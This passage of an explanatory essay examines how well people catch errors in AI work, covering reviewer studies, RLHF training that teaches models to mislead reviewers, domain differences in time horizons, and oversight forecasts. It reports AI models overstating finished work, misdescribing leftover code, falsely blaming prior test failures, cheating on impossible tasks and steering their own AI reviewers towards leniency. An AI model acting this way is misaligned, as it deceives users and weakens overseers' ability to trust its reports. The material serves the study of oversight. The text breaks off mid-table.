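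In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), twenty people who had used coding agents answered multiple-choice questions about ten recorded runs, such as where an error was or what had caused it. They were faster and more accurate with a visual display of the run than with the agent's ordinary logs. But they had to explain a run, whereas participants in the browser study had to decide whether anything was wrong. A better display may help more with explaining a known failure than with noticing an unknown one.

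People and AI may also notice different kinds of errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person and a team of AI agents through three live experiments. Agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The person caught 18%, 8% and 18% of the errors that the team corrected. These percentages exclude errors that nobody caught, so the person's true detection rate was probably lower.

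## Errors that leave no visible sign

Mistakes are easy to miss in long runs, but people also miss them in code that takes only a few minutes to read. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used an AI agent to write short Python functions. Each did six tasks, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent's code was correct in one task, contained a silent defect in another and visibly failed in the third. The researchers had planted the defects.

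Before participants could hand over a function, it had to pass automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. Code with a silent defect passed them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

The reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%), and their confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly lower on these tasks than on the ones they fixed (4.12 against 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second).

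Participants readily identified faulty code when the failure was visible. The researchers give no detection rate for these tasks, and a high one would mean little because the failed checks came with a comment explaining the problem, and participants couldn't move on until the checks passed.

### Where checking broke down

One task involved a billing function that adds up what each member owes from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. If a member paid $50 and got $50 back, the total should have been zero, but the code returned $50.

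The researchers followed all 71 attempts through the stages that a successful check has to pass. The examples in this table come from the billing task:

| Stage | Example | Attempts that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Any check beyond the automatic ones | Rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to "check" its code | 65 of 71 |
| Relevant check | Test one of the requirements, such as how cancelled charges count | 40 |
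| Revealing evidence | Enter a charge and an equal refund, and get a total above zero | 35 |
| Recognition | Realise that the total should be zero | 30 |
| Repair | Correct the refund rule and confirm that it works | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects without a targeted test, which brings the total to 28.

Most people checked the code, but often in a way that couldn't have exposed the defect. In 23 of the 43 failures, they ran only generic checks. If everyone had run a relevant check, and the later stages had gone as well as they did in the 40 attempts that included one, participants would have fixed about 65% of the defects. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who ran relevant checks may have been better reviewers or had easier defects to find.

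In nine failures, participants had already produced the evidence they needed. In five of these, they didn't realise what it meant, and more testing would not have helped because the wrong result was already on the screen. In the other four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

The task required the function to handle both upper and lower case, but the supplied example never mixed them. One participant noticed this and wrote a test, which the code failed. Another assumed the code was correct once it had passed the tests and automatic checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers used the same shortcut. Some participants asked the agent to write the tests, but if the agent had misunderstood the task, its tests could contain the same mistake.

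Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that difference must be time spent on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged its reviewers by how much they clicked and typed could easily miss the most useful part of their work.

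### Six Python tasks, six detection rates

The overall rate of 39% conceals large differences between tasks. The last two columns of this table put each task's rate into the formula for accepted errors, first for an AI that gets 90% of its work right and then for one that gets 50% right:

| Task | Silent defect | Defects fixed | Wrong share of accepted work, p = 0.9 | Wrong share of accepted work, p = 0.5 |
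|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 (8%) | 9% | 48% |
| Attendance | Drops members from all but one of their classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 8% | 43% |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7% | 40% |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 6% | 35% |
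| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 5% | 33% |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 3% | 20% |
| All tasks | | 28 of 71 (39%) | 6% | 38% |

Each of these tasks required one Python function, and participants spent an average of six to ten minutes on each, so neither subject area nor task length can explain much of the spread. The conflicts defect was a single extra character, "<=" where the code needed "<", and it mattered only when one class started exactly when another ended. The billing brief mentioned refunds, so anyone who tried each kind of charge would have found the defect. The equipment and waitlist defects were nearly the same mistake, and participants fixed them at similar rates.

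With only about 12 attempts per task, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 38% for conflicts and as low as 43% for billing. Comparing the highest and lowest of six rates also exaggerates the spread. But participants had little idea which tasks were giving them trouble. Their average confidence on the conflicts task was 4.08 out of 5, although 11 of 12 submitted wrong code.

The researchers didn't foresee the spread either, and it hadn't shown up when they piloted the tasks. A forecaster might therefore have struggled to rate in advance how subtle these defects would be.

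Reviewers' skill mattered too. Self-rated beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. But the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and one more repair by a beginner would have raised that group's rate by about eight percentage points. Less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

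The AI's success rate and the reviewers' detection rate may be related, although the formula treats them as independent. In this study, two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the researchers treat this as suggestive. If people do relax that quickly, a more reliable AI would reduce accepted errors by less than the table shows. With a detection rate of 1 in 11, an AI that gets 90% of its work right would leave 9% of accepted work wrong instead of 6%.

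After the first round, the researchers showed participants which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were more often relevant to the task (63% of attempts, up from 50%), though they were no more likely to run extra checks. Practice may account for some of the gain. Even so, showing reviewers what they missed takes few resources, and a company could do it with defects it planted itself.

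Some participants told the researchers that the tasks felt unimportant, so people may check more carefully at work. But real projects are much larger than one function, which makes it harder to know what to test.

### How training can favour hidden errors

Training can produce errors that reviewers tend to miss, even if no one plants them. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. A mistake that people don't notice can then earn the same reward as correct work.

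Suppose a model does 400 tasks and gets 200 right. Of its mistakes, 100 are obvious and 100 are subtle. Reviewers catch 90 of the obvious mistakes and 20 of the subtle ones, so they approve 10 obvious mistakes and 80 subtle ones. If training shifts the model's future mistakes to the same mix as the approved ones, eight out of nine will be subtle, and reviewers will catch 28% of mistakes instead of 55%. If the model still gets half of its work right, the share of approved work that is wrong will rise from 31% to 42%. To keep that share at 31%, the model would have to get about 62% of its work right.

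Careless reviewers make this worse because they approve more of the subtle mistakes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of weakened oversight.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models with seven billion parameters each. One model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether each program was correct. They could write and run their own tests. The other model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and 35 reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer.

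For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had relied on about two simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar answers and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. The table shows how often reviewers approved wrong work:

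| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but reviewers approved their work more often. In programming, the share of wrong answers that reviewers caught fell from about 70% to 52%. For an AI that gets half of its work right, that drop would raise the share of accepted work that is wrong from 23% to 32%. With the task-specific reward model, reviewers misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

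Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, the reviewer accepted the trained model's program, which passed 27% of the benchmark's full set of tests, but not the original model's program, which passed 58%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Reviewers spent slightly longer on them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

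When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often. The weak reward therefore seems to have been the cause.

### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment reveals much about ordinary training. They found that the code for the question-answering task cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model was given no passage at all. Under those conditions, the model could still learn to write convincing answers but could hardly learn to write correct ones.

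They reran the version with the general reward model, using the full passages, a newer language model and some other changes. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they took out the text that had been missing originally but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern must have depended on more than the missing text.

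Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human reviewers or retrain the programming model. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the programming result. Wen's team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because people under time pressure can't read long sources either. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper doesn't mention this.

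The critique does not undermine the human measurements, so the experiment is still good evidence that a model trained against a weak check can produce mistakes that fool people. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF does so by default, because in the corrected version the reward model had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the model learned to answer correctly. A developer can easily give the reward model the rest of a story, but perhaps nobody has the information needed to judge a business strategy or a research plan when the model is being trained.

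### Overselling work that is hard to check

Greenblatt described similar problems with much stronger models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He mainly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he found often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they hadn't. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, and on tasks that a program couldn't easily check. He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that the main cause is training that did a poor job of grading hard-to-check work.

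In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something to finish. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but didn't make the program use them. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. The model's summary described the leftover old code as kept for compatibility. A reviewer who read the summary and saw the passing tests would probably have approved the work. When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it hadn't.

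He found that models usually gave honest answers to direct questions like this. Another model built a dataset of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but included the answer to one of the steps in the question. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, then identified the problem as soon as he asked whether there were any issues. Asking takes very little effort, so anyone who reviews an AI's work can do it routinely.

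A second AI can also ask the questions, but Greenblatt found that AI reviewers were fairly easy to persuade. They sometimes accepted a misleading write-up even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred, and they were much more likely to miss cheating when he hadn't. When the working model started its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a gentler review. Attempts that cheated could also get better reviews than honest ones because they looked better, even though they accomplished less.

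Adding layers of review helps less when the layers miss the same errors. If a person and an AI each catch half of the errors independently, together they catch 75%, but if the same write-up misleads them both, they may catch little more than half. Greenblatt estimates that his own combination of prompts and reviewers, which he had to tailor to each problem, fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of another.

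His evidence is his own experience as a user and what others told him. He often gives models tasks near the limit of their abilities and leaves them to work alone for long periods. He expects fewer problems when someone works closely with a model on ordinary software. He also says it is often unclear whether a model was hiding a failure or hadn't understood the task.

An AI company researcher who replied to the post valued its observations but thought it neglected some good news. In the researcher's view, current models don't pursue harmful goals across many situations or strategically undermine their training, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed with much of this but was less sure of some claims. Whether a model means to mislead is important for judging how dangerous it is, but it matters less to a reviewer with a passing test suite and an unfinished program,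 who will approve the wrong work either way.

Other replies questioned how unusual the behaviour is. One compared it to employees hiding mistakes because their employer rewards looking competent, and suggested that the problem might be easier to fix in an AI than in a large organisation. Another argued that much of this work is only hard to check at first. A strategy memo's predictions, for example, can be checked six months later, and developers could train on the results. Several users reported the same problems as Greenblatt. One said that Opus 4.6 broke working code several times a week and then claimed, without checking, that the test had been failing before its changes. People with bad experiences are more likely to reply to such a post, so these reports can't establish how common the problem is.

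Anthropic has since claimed improvements in many of these behaviours for Claude Opus 4.7 and described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far. But Greenblatt notes that Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to, a rate similar to earlier models'. He also objects to measuring progress on a fixed set of tasks, because the problems appear mostly on work that is hard for the current model. A better model may therefore behave well on last year's tasks but still oversell its work on harder ones.

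Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be much less common within a year, on tasks equally demanding for the models of the time, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it very likely to persist on work where experts often disagree and no program can check the result.

A company could test this by repeating Wen and colleagues' comparison with each new model. It would collect tasks that both the old and new models got wrong, ask people to review the answers without telling them which model wrote which, and check whether they approve the new model's wrong answers more often.

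## What subject area still explains

Detection rates varied widely among the six Python tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, but a study of one subject can't show how much more they would vary between subjects. To measure that, researchers need tasks from different fields that are similar in length and checkability and contain equally subtle errors.

Chess and Go are fairly similar in length and checkability. A serious game of either takes hours, and anyone who knows the rules can work out who won. But computers became better than people at chess in 1997 and at Go only in 2016, a 19-year gap that a forecast based only on length and checkability would have missed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* attributes the delay to Go's much larger number of possible positions, which is also a property of the task but isn't one of the three features.

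A horizon measured on chess would also have been a poor guide to other subject areas. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) reports a speculative calculation in which chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons in several subjects from nine existing benchmarks. It chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long people take and find published scores for many leading models. The horizons are now out of date, but the differences between subjects are still useful:

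| Subject | 50% horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and coding | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use (clicking through websites and programs) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Doubled at a similar rate |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | Doubled about every 20 months |

A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use was almost two years behind coding, which matches METR's estimate.

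This is good evidence for the subject view. The difficulty of the final check can't explain the gap, because nearly all benchmark tasks are easy to score, and the computer-use tasks had short horizons even though a program could check the results. Task length can't explain it either, because a horizon already takes length into account.

The estimates are rough, however. METR had results on individual tasks for some benchmarks but only an overall percentage for others. One percentage can't determine both the horizon and β, the slope of the success curve, so for those benchmarks METR assumed that β was 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the real one. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

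The assumption about β can greatly change the estimated horizon. On a benchmark with equal numbers of one-minute, four-minute and 16-minute tasks, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of four minutes whatever β is, because the shorter and longer tasks balance. For a model that scores 95%, a β of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 190 minutes, about 12 times the length of the longest task, while a β of 1.2 gives only 47 minutes. METR found that the method greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles with a steep curve.

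The assumed slope probably doesn't explain the gap in computer use. According to Ho, the best score on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, was a little over 40% in May 2025, and the slope matters least for scores in that range.

The human times were also rough. One of METR's researchers timed himself on 28 contest problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he relied on how long similar puzzles had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For self-driving, METR took the average time between human takeovers and assumed a constant risk of takeover, so an average of 60 minutes would give a horizon of about 42 minutes. The data came from users of Tesla's system, and METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead, so the slow growth may reflect Tesla's product more than self-driving in general.

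Differences of this size still existed in January 2026, when a METR researcher estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Where length and price don't predict success

Length predicts success only weakly when the task is answering questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4% about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. If the typical lengths were one minute and 45 minutes, each doubling lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.15, compared with 0.6 on METR's own tasks. Extending the trend, METR calculated that the success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. It decided that a horizon would be meaningless here and left video out of its main comparison.

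But video length can differ from task length. Someone can skip through an hour of film in a few minutes to find out what colour a car was. METR also looked at the length of the relevant segments, using GPT-4o-mini and 3,000 questions from another benchmark. The success rate fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of segment length, but the data were also consistent with no effect. METR couldn't find data on how long people take to answer such questions, so human working time might still predict success.

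The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are harder to dismiss because METR had experts' estimates of how long each question takes. Length seemed to matter a lot for GPT-4 Turbo, but the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones. Mistakes in the answer key may be part of the reason. If most of the questions a strong model still "fails" have wrong answers in the key, length will have little effect on which ones it fails.

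Task length seemed to have a larger effect on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own tasks. The METR researcher estimated that a hard puzzle takes five times as long as an easy one (40 minutes against eight). For length to have the same effect on both, hard puzzles would have to take about 40 times as long. Hard puzzles are probably difficult in other ways, such as needing a cleverer idea.

Price also fails as a measure of difficulty in at least one case. SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance software jobs, each with the price a client paid. Higher-paying jobs should usually take longer, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 did not correlate significantly with price. Half a year later, the researcher at METR still didn't know why. Perhaps clients pay extra for urgency, or for work that is tedious for people but not for an AI.

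None of these results shows that subject area would have predicted better. SWE-Lancer and METR's own tasks both involve software, so a forecaster who used subject area alone would have expected similar results on both.

### A comparison of 22 job families

A newer study covers far more kinds of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to text-based tasks from almost every part of the American economy. The answers came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. Each rater had at least six months' experience in the job and judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits. The table shows five of the 22 job families:

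| Job family | Average task length | Answers accepted without edits | Change in log-odds when tasks are ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 10.1 hours | 49.8% | +0.07 |
| Community and social service | 11.2 hours | 61.5% | −0.24 |
| Construction and extraction | 12.1 hours | 68.4% | −0.04 |
| Architecture and engineering | 21.3 hours | 55.1% | −0.34 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 3.8 hours | 64.9% | −0.06 |

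The tasks in the first three rows have similar average lengths, but their acceptance rates differ by up to 19 percentage points. Across all jobs, a task ten times as long had an acceptance rate only about seven points lower, and the slope was a quarter of the one Mertens and colleagues got from METR's original results. They also conclude that the effect of length does not carry over from one job family to another.

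Some of those differences in slope may be due to chance. The legal figure comes from 600 ratings, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.32 to +0.46, a range that includes the slopes of nearly all the other families. The contrast between engineering and healthcare is more convincing because both estimates come from thousands of ratings.

Mertens and colleagues offer an explanation that relies on a task feature. Suppose that an answer is acceptable only if the AI completes a chain of dependent steps without a fatal mistake, and that the number of those steps grows with task length T as

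number of dependent steps = N₀ × T^γ.

A task ten times as long has ten times as many dependent steps if γ is 1, but fewer than twice as many if γ is 0.25, because most of the extra work then consists of separate pieces. Success should therefore fall steeply with length when γ is 1 and only slightly when it is 0.25. The slope would then depend on how the work splits up, and subject would matter only because long tasks in some jobs are more sequential. But the researchers infer γ from the slopes rather than measuring it, so their data can't confirm this explanation.

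The acceptance rates also don't measure how much of the work was right. A rater who overlooks a mistake accepts the answer, and the study counts it as a success. Suppose that AI gets half of its answers right in both law and construction. If lawyers catch every wrong answer and construction workers catch 62% of them, lawyers will accept 50% of the answers and construction workers 69%. Those are almost exactly the observed rates, but the difference would come from weaker oversight in construction, not from AI being worse at law. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to give raters answers that are known to be wrong.

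The study's format may hide other differences. Every task had to fit into a prompt of about 150 words, and the models could write at most 700 words in reply. These limits suit a safety notice much better than a long contract.

### Reviewers who know the subject

Subject can also affect the detection rate directly, because a reviewer has to know something about the work. For the *GPQA* benchmark (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), specialists wrote difficult four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and other people answered them. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the same field got 65% right. Skilled people from other fields got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question.

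If people either know the answer or guess, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%. If they had reviewed an AI's answers instead, and rejected only those they knew to be wrong, they would have caught the same shares of its mistakes. For an AI that gets half of the questions right, 32% of the answers accepted by specialists would be wrong. For outsiders the figure would be 47%, compared with 50% without any review.

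This calculation may be too pessimistic about outsiders, because checking a proposed answer can be easier than finding one. The AI could help them by citing a source or showing its working, but it could also mislead them by arguing persuasively for a wrong answer. The gap between specialists and outsiders is also larger here than it would be on ordinary questions, because the researchers paid the writers bonuses for questions that specialists could answer and outsiders couldn't.

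The outsiders weren't less able than the specialists. A physicist who struggled with the chemistry questions could have been a specialist on the physics ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that chemistry is harder to oversee than physics, but that a reviewer's knowledge has to match the task. This matters most when an organisation has experts in some fields and not in others. A software company that asks its engineers to approve an AI-drafted employment contract has a problem that none of the three features describes. (In Python, too, beginners missed more silent defects than advanced programmers.)

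The shortage also affects METR's time horizons. A science question that takes a specialist 20 minutes counts as a 20-minute task, even if nobody available to check the answer could solve it in a week.

### AI judges that know some subjects better than others

If people use AI to help with review, the detection rate also depends on what the AI has learned to judge. Developers have much more material for training AI to judge code and mathematics than legal work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls for more evaluations of how far current models' reasoning skills carry over to fields such as law and science.

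Some evidence comes from *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI judges 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law and asked them to pick the better answer in each. The best general model, Claude Opus 4.7, chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the best model trained specifically as a reward model. Reward models had been among the best judges on earlier benchmarks with general questions. The researchers think they probably fell behind here because good legal training data is lacking, and that what a model learns from people's general preferences hardly transfers to law.

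The large general models may have won mainly because of their size, since the top reward models had only eight billion parameters. Training on general preferences seems to have helped slightly even in law. One of the top reward models was trained from Qwen3-8B, a general model, and scored 78.1%, compared with 75.7% for Qwen3-8B itself. A shortage of legal data also wouldn't explain why a model specialised in law scored only 74.7%, or why additional training on legal comparisons brought small and inconsistent gains.

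Checkability made a clear difference within law. Huang and colleagues repeated the test with five models and gave them a reference answer each time. Average accuracy rose from 80% to 89% for decision tasks, such as predicting the sentence in a criminal case, but hardly changed for drafting tasks, such as writing an indictment (75% to 76%). When a question has one right answer, a reference answer works almost like an answer key. A good indictment can differ from the reference in many ways, so the model still has to decide which differences matter.

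The type of error also matters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted four kinds of error in answers to questions from medicine, law, arithmetic, science and other fields, then had seven AI judges pick the better of two answers. On the items that at least one judge got wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate overall, at 90%. But when the worse answer left out an important qualification, it was right only 59% of the time, compared with about 70% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

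These figures combine all the subjects, but they suggest how a judge could look worse at law without lacking legal knowledge. If most errors in legal advice are missing exceptions and most errors in arithmetic are false statements, a judge that overlooks omissions will do badly in law and well in arithmetic.

### A subject as a bundle of features

Defenders of the feature view can give the same reply to most of the evidence so far. Subjects differ in their tools, the feedback an agent gets while it works, the available tests, the common kinds of error and the supply of reviewers. Any of these differences could be the cause when AI does worse in one subject than another.

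The gap METR found in computer use is an example. Of the 550 failed attempts examined in OSWorld, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The agents had often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place. This looks like a problem with the interface, and better tools might fix it. However, METR doubts that clicking explains the poor results on WebArena, the other computer-use benchmark, where agents could read a page's underlying structure instead of looking at a picture of it.

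Robotics allows a more direct test, because researchers can change the tools while keeping the subject the same. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites an experiment in which models could control a robot only by choosing from a list of ready-made skills. This restriction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 11% to 63% but lowered GPT-6 Astra's from 92% to 61%. Astra recovered most of the loss when it could choose when to use the skills. On another set of 42 robot tasks, Astra's reported success rates ranged from 22% to 85%, depending on the software around the model and the rules of the test.

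A manager who asked how good AI is "at robotics" could therefore get very different answers about the same model and the same tasks. Replacing subjects with a fixed list of features is also risky. In the first experiment, the same interface helped one model and hurt the other, so its effect has to be measured again for each new model.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to describe the bundles for the whole American economy. They had an AI model score almost 18,000 work tasks on eight features that make a task suitable for training, including how easily someone can check the result, how soon feedback arrives and whether software can operate the necessary tools. Tasks that need a human body scored zero. Computer and mathematical jobs had the highest average score, at 56 out of 100, and construction jobs had the lowest, at 8.

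The scores had a standard deviation of 28.9 across tasks and 18.5 across occupations. Squaring these figures suggests that differences between occupations account for roughly 40% of the variation, and differences between tasks within the same occupation account for the rest. A person's job is therefore a useful but limited guide to the features of their tasks. Much of that 40% probably comes from the difference between physical and desk work. The model's input for each task also included the job title, so general impressions of a job may have influenced the scores.

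The eight features tended to rise and fall together, and a single combined score captured 69% of the variation in them. This makes it hard to tell which feature matters. If subjects with good tests also have fast feedback, good tools and plenty of training data, comparing software with law can't separate the effects of these features.

### Two tables with the same gap

An invented example shows why raw differences between subjects can't settle the question. A company has approved 1,000 pieces of AI work in software and 1,000 in law. It later finds that 10% of the approved software and 25% of the approved legal work was wrong. Most of the software was cheap to check, and most of the legal work was expensive to check. When the company separates the two kinds, it might find this:

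| Wrong share of approved work | Cheap to check | Expensive to check | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | 5% (40 of 800) | 30% (60 of 200) | 10% |
| **Law** | 5% (10 of 200) | 30% (240 of 800) | 25% |

The gap between the subjects has disappeared. Law did worse overall only because more of its work was hard to check. If the company found an easy way to check contracts, its legal work should become as reliable as its software.

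But the company might instead find this:

| Wrong share of approved work | Cheap to check | Expensive to check | All work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | 8% (64 of 800) | 18% (36 of 200) | 10% |
| **Law** | 17% (34 of 200) | 27% (216 of 800) | 25% |

The totals are the same as before, but law is now nine points worse in both columns. In either subject, work that is hard to check is ten points worse than work that is easy to check. Checkability accounts for six points of the original 15-point gap, and something else about law accounts for the other nine.

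The remaining gap between legal and software tasks may not be caused by the subject itself. The legal tasks may have been longer, or their errors more subtle. Tasks rated equally easy to check may also have different kinds of checks, such as a full test suite in software and a list of required clauses in law. If the list is the weaker check, the company has not held checkability fixed. The gap shows that the features measured so far don't fully explain the failures, and measuring others could shrink it further.

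Defenders of the feature view can always propose another feature when the existing ones don't explain a result. But a feature such as "needs knowledge of employment law" is just the subject area under another name. A fair test therefore has to fix the list of features before anyone sees the results.

### An experiment that could separate them

*InteractiveWorld* (2026) did part of what such a test requires. It ran eight models on 120 tasks from six families and compared short and long tasks within each family, so that differences between families couldn't affect the result. Success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest. *InteractiveWorld* cautions that this doesn't prove length is the cause, because longer tasks may differ in other ways too.

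To test the effect of subject area, researchers would compare subject areas while holding task features fixed. They could choose four, such as software, law, medicine and chemistry, and have people in each field time a set of one-hour and eight-hour tasks. For every task, half of the reviewers would get a reliable test or answer key and half would not, which would vary checkability without changing the subject. The researchers would then plant errors that a separate group of reviewers had rated for subtlety.

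The reviewers also have to be comparable. Each subject would need one group of its own specialists, who had done equally well across subjects at finding known errors in their field, and another group of specialists from one of the other three subjects. All reviewers would have the same amount of time. The researchers would record how many wrong pieces of work each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected, and separately measure how often the AI's work was right.

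The possible results point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause of the subject gap |
|---|---|
| Detection rates match once the features and reviewers match | The features, as the strong form of the rival view predicts |
| A gap appears only when outsiders review the work | Missing expertise |
| Detection rates match, but the AI makes more mistakes in one subject | Training data, or another difference in the AI's ability |
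| Specialists still catch fewer errors in one subject | The subject, or a feature that nobody measured |

To test the weak form, researchers could set aside some tasks from every subject and see whether the features or the subject better predict the reviewers' results on them. For a stricter test, they could set aside a whole subject and see whether, for example, a formula fitted to software, medicine and chemistry also works for law. Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that a formula based only on length would fail.

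The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reviewers catch 60% of errors in one subject and 50% in another, researchers need almost 400 reviews of wrong work in each subject, far more than the 71 in *Looks Fine to Me*. Some of the combinations of features they need would also be hard to find. Software with a full test suite is common, but an eight-hour piece of legal advice with a reliable answer key is rare, and one written for the study might not resemble the work that lawyers do.

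## Do forecasts by subject mislead planning?

Until someone runs an experiment like that, people have to plan oversight with existing forecasts, many of which give a date for a whole subject. For example, a forecaster may say that AI will manage week-long software jobs by a certain month.

### From a benchmark to a date

Such a forecast usually starts with a benchmark. The forecaster collects the scores of successive models, fits a trend and extends it to a threshold. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, does this with METR's data. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons, leaves out models above 16 hours, and finds when the line reaches a workday (8 hours), a week (40), a month (167) and a year (2,000). With a constant doubling time,

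months to threshold = doubling time in months × log2(threshold / current horizon).

A 12-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches a 40-hour threshold after 1.74 doublings, or about seven months. The 80% horizon is about a fifth as long, so it reaches 40 hours nine months after that.

*The Customer Is the Builder* puts a range around each forecast date by drawing random samples of models 10,000 times and refitting the trend line each time. The range shows how much the choice of models matters, but it ignores uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks. The paper also fits the trend to older models and compares it with newer ones, which can show that the trend held in the past but not that it will continue. Outside software, a forecaster may lack the data to do this, because Chen and colleagues found only a small set of benchmarks that report how long people take.

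### What an oversight date also needs

A capability date is when AI becomes able to do something. An oversight date is when reviewers' approval stops being good evidence that the work is correct, and it also depends on how long the delegated jobs are and what share of the errors reviewers catch.

Suppose a model has a four-hour horizon that doubles every four months, with β = 0.6. As in the earlier example, a reviewer catches 80% of wrong work on jobs of up to eight hours, and proportionally less on longer jobs because she runs out of time to read. A test catches 80% at every length. The company can keep delegating four-hour jobs, or it can always delegate jobs as long as the AI's horizon. The last three rows show the wrong share of accepted work:

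| | Now | In 4 months | In 8 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's 50% horizon | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Four-hour jobs, checked by reading | 17% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
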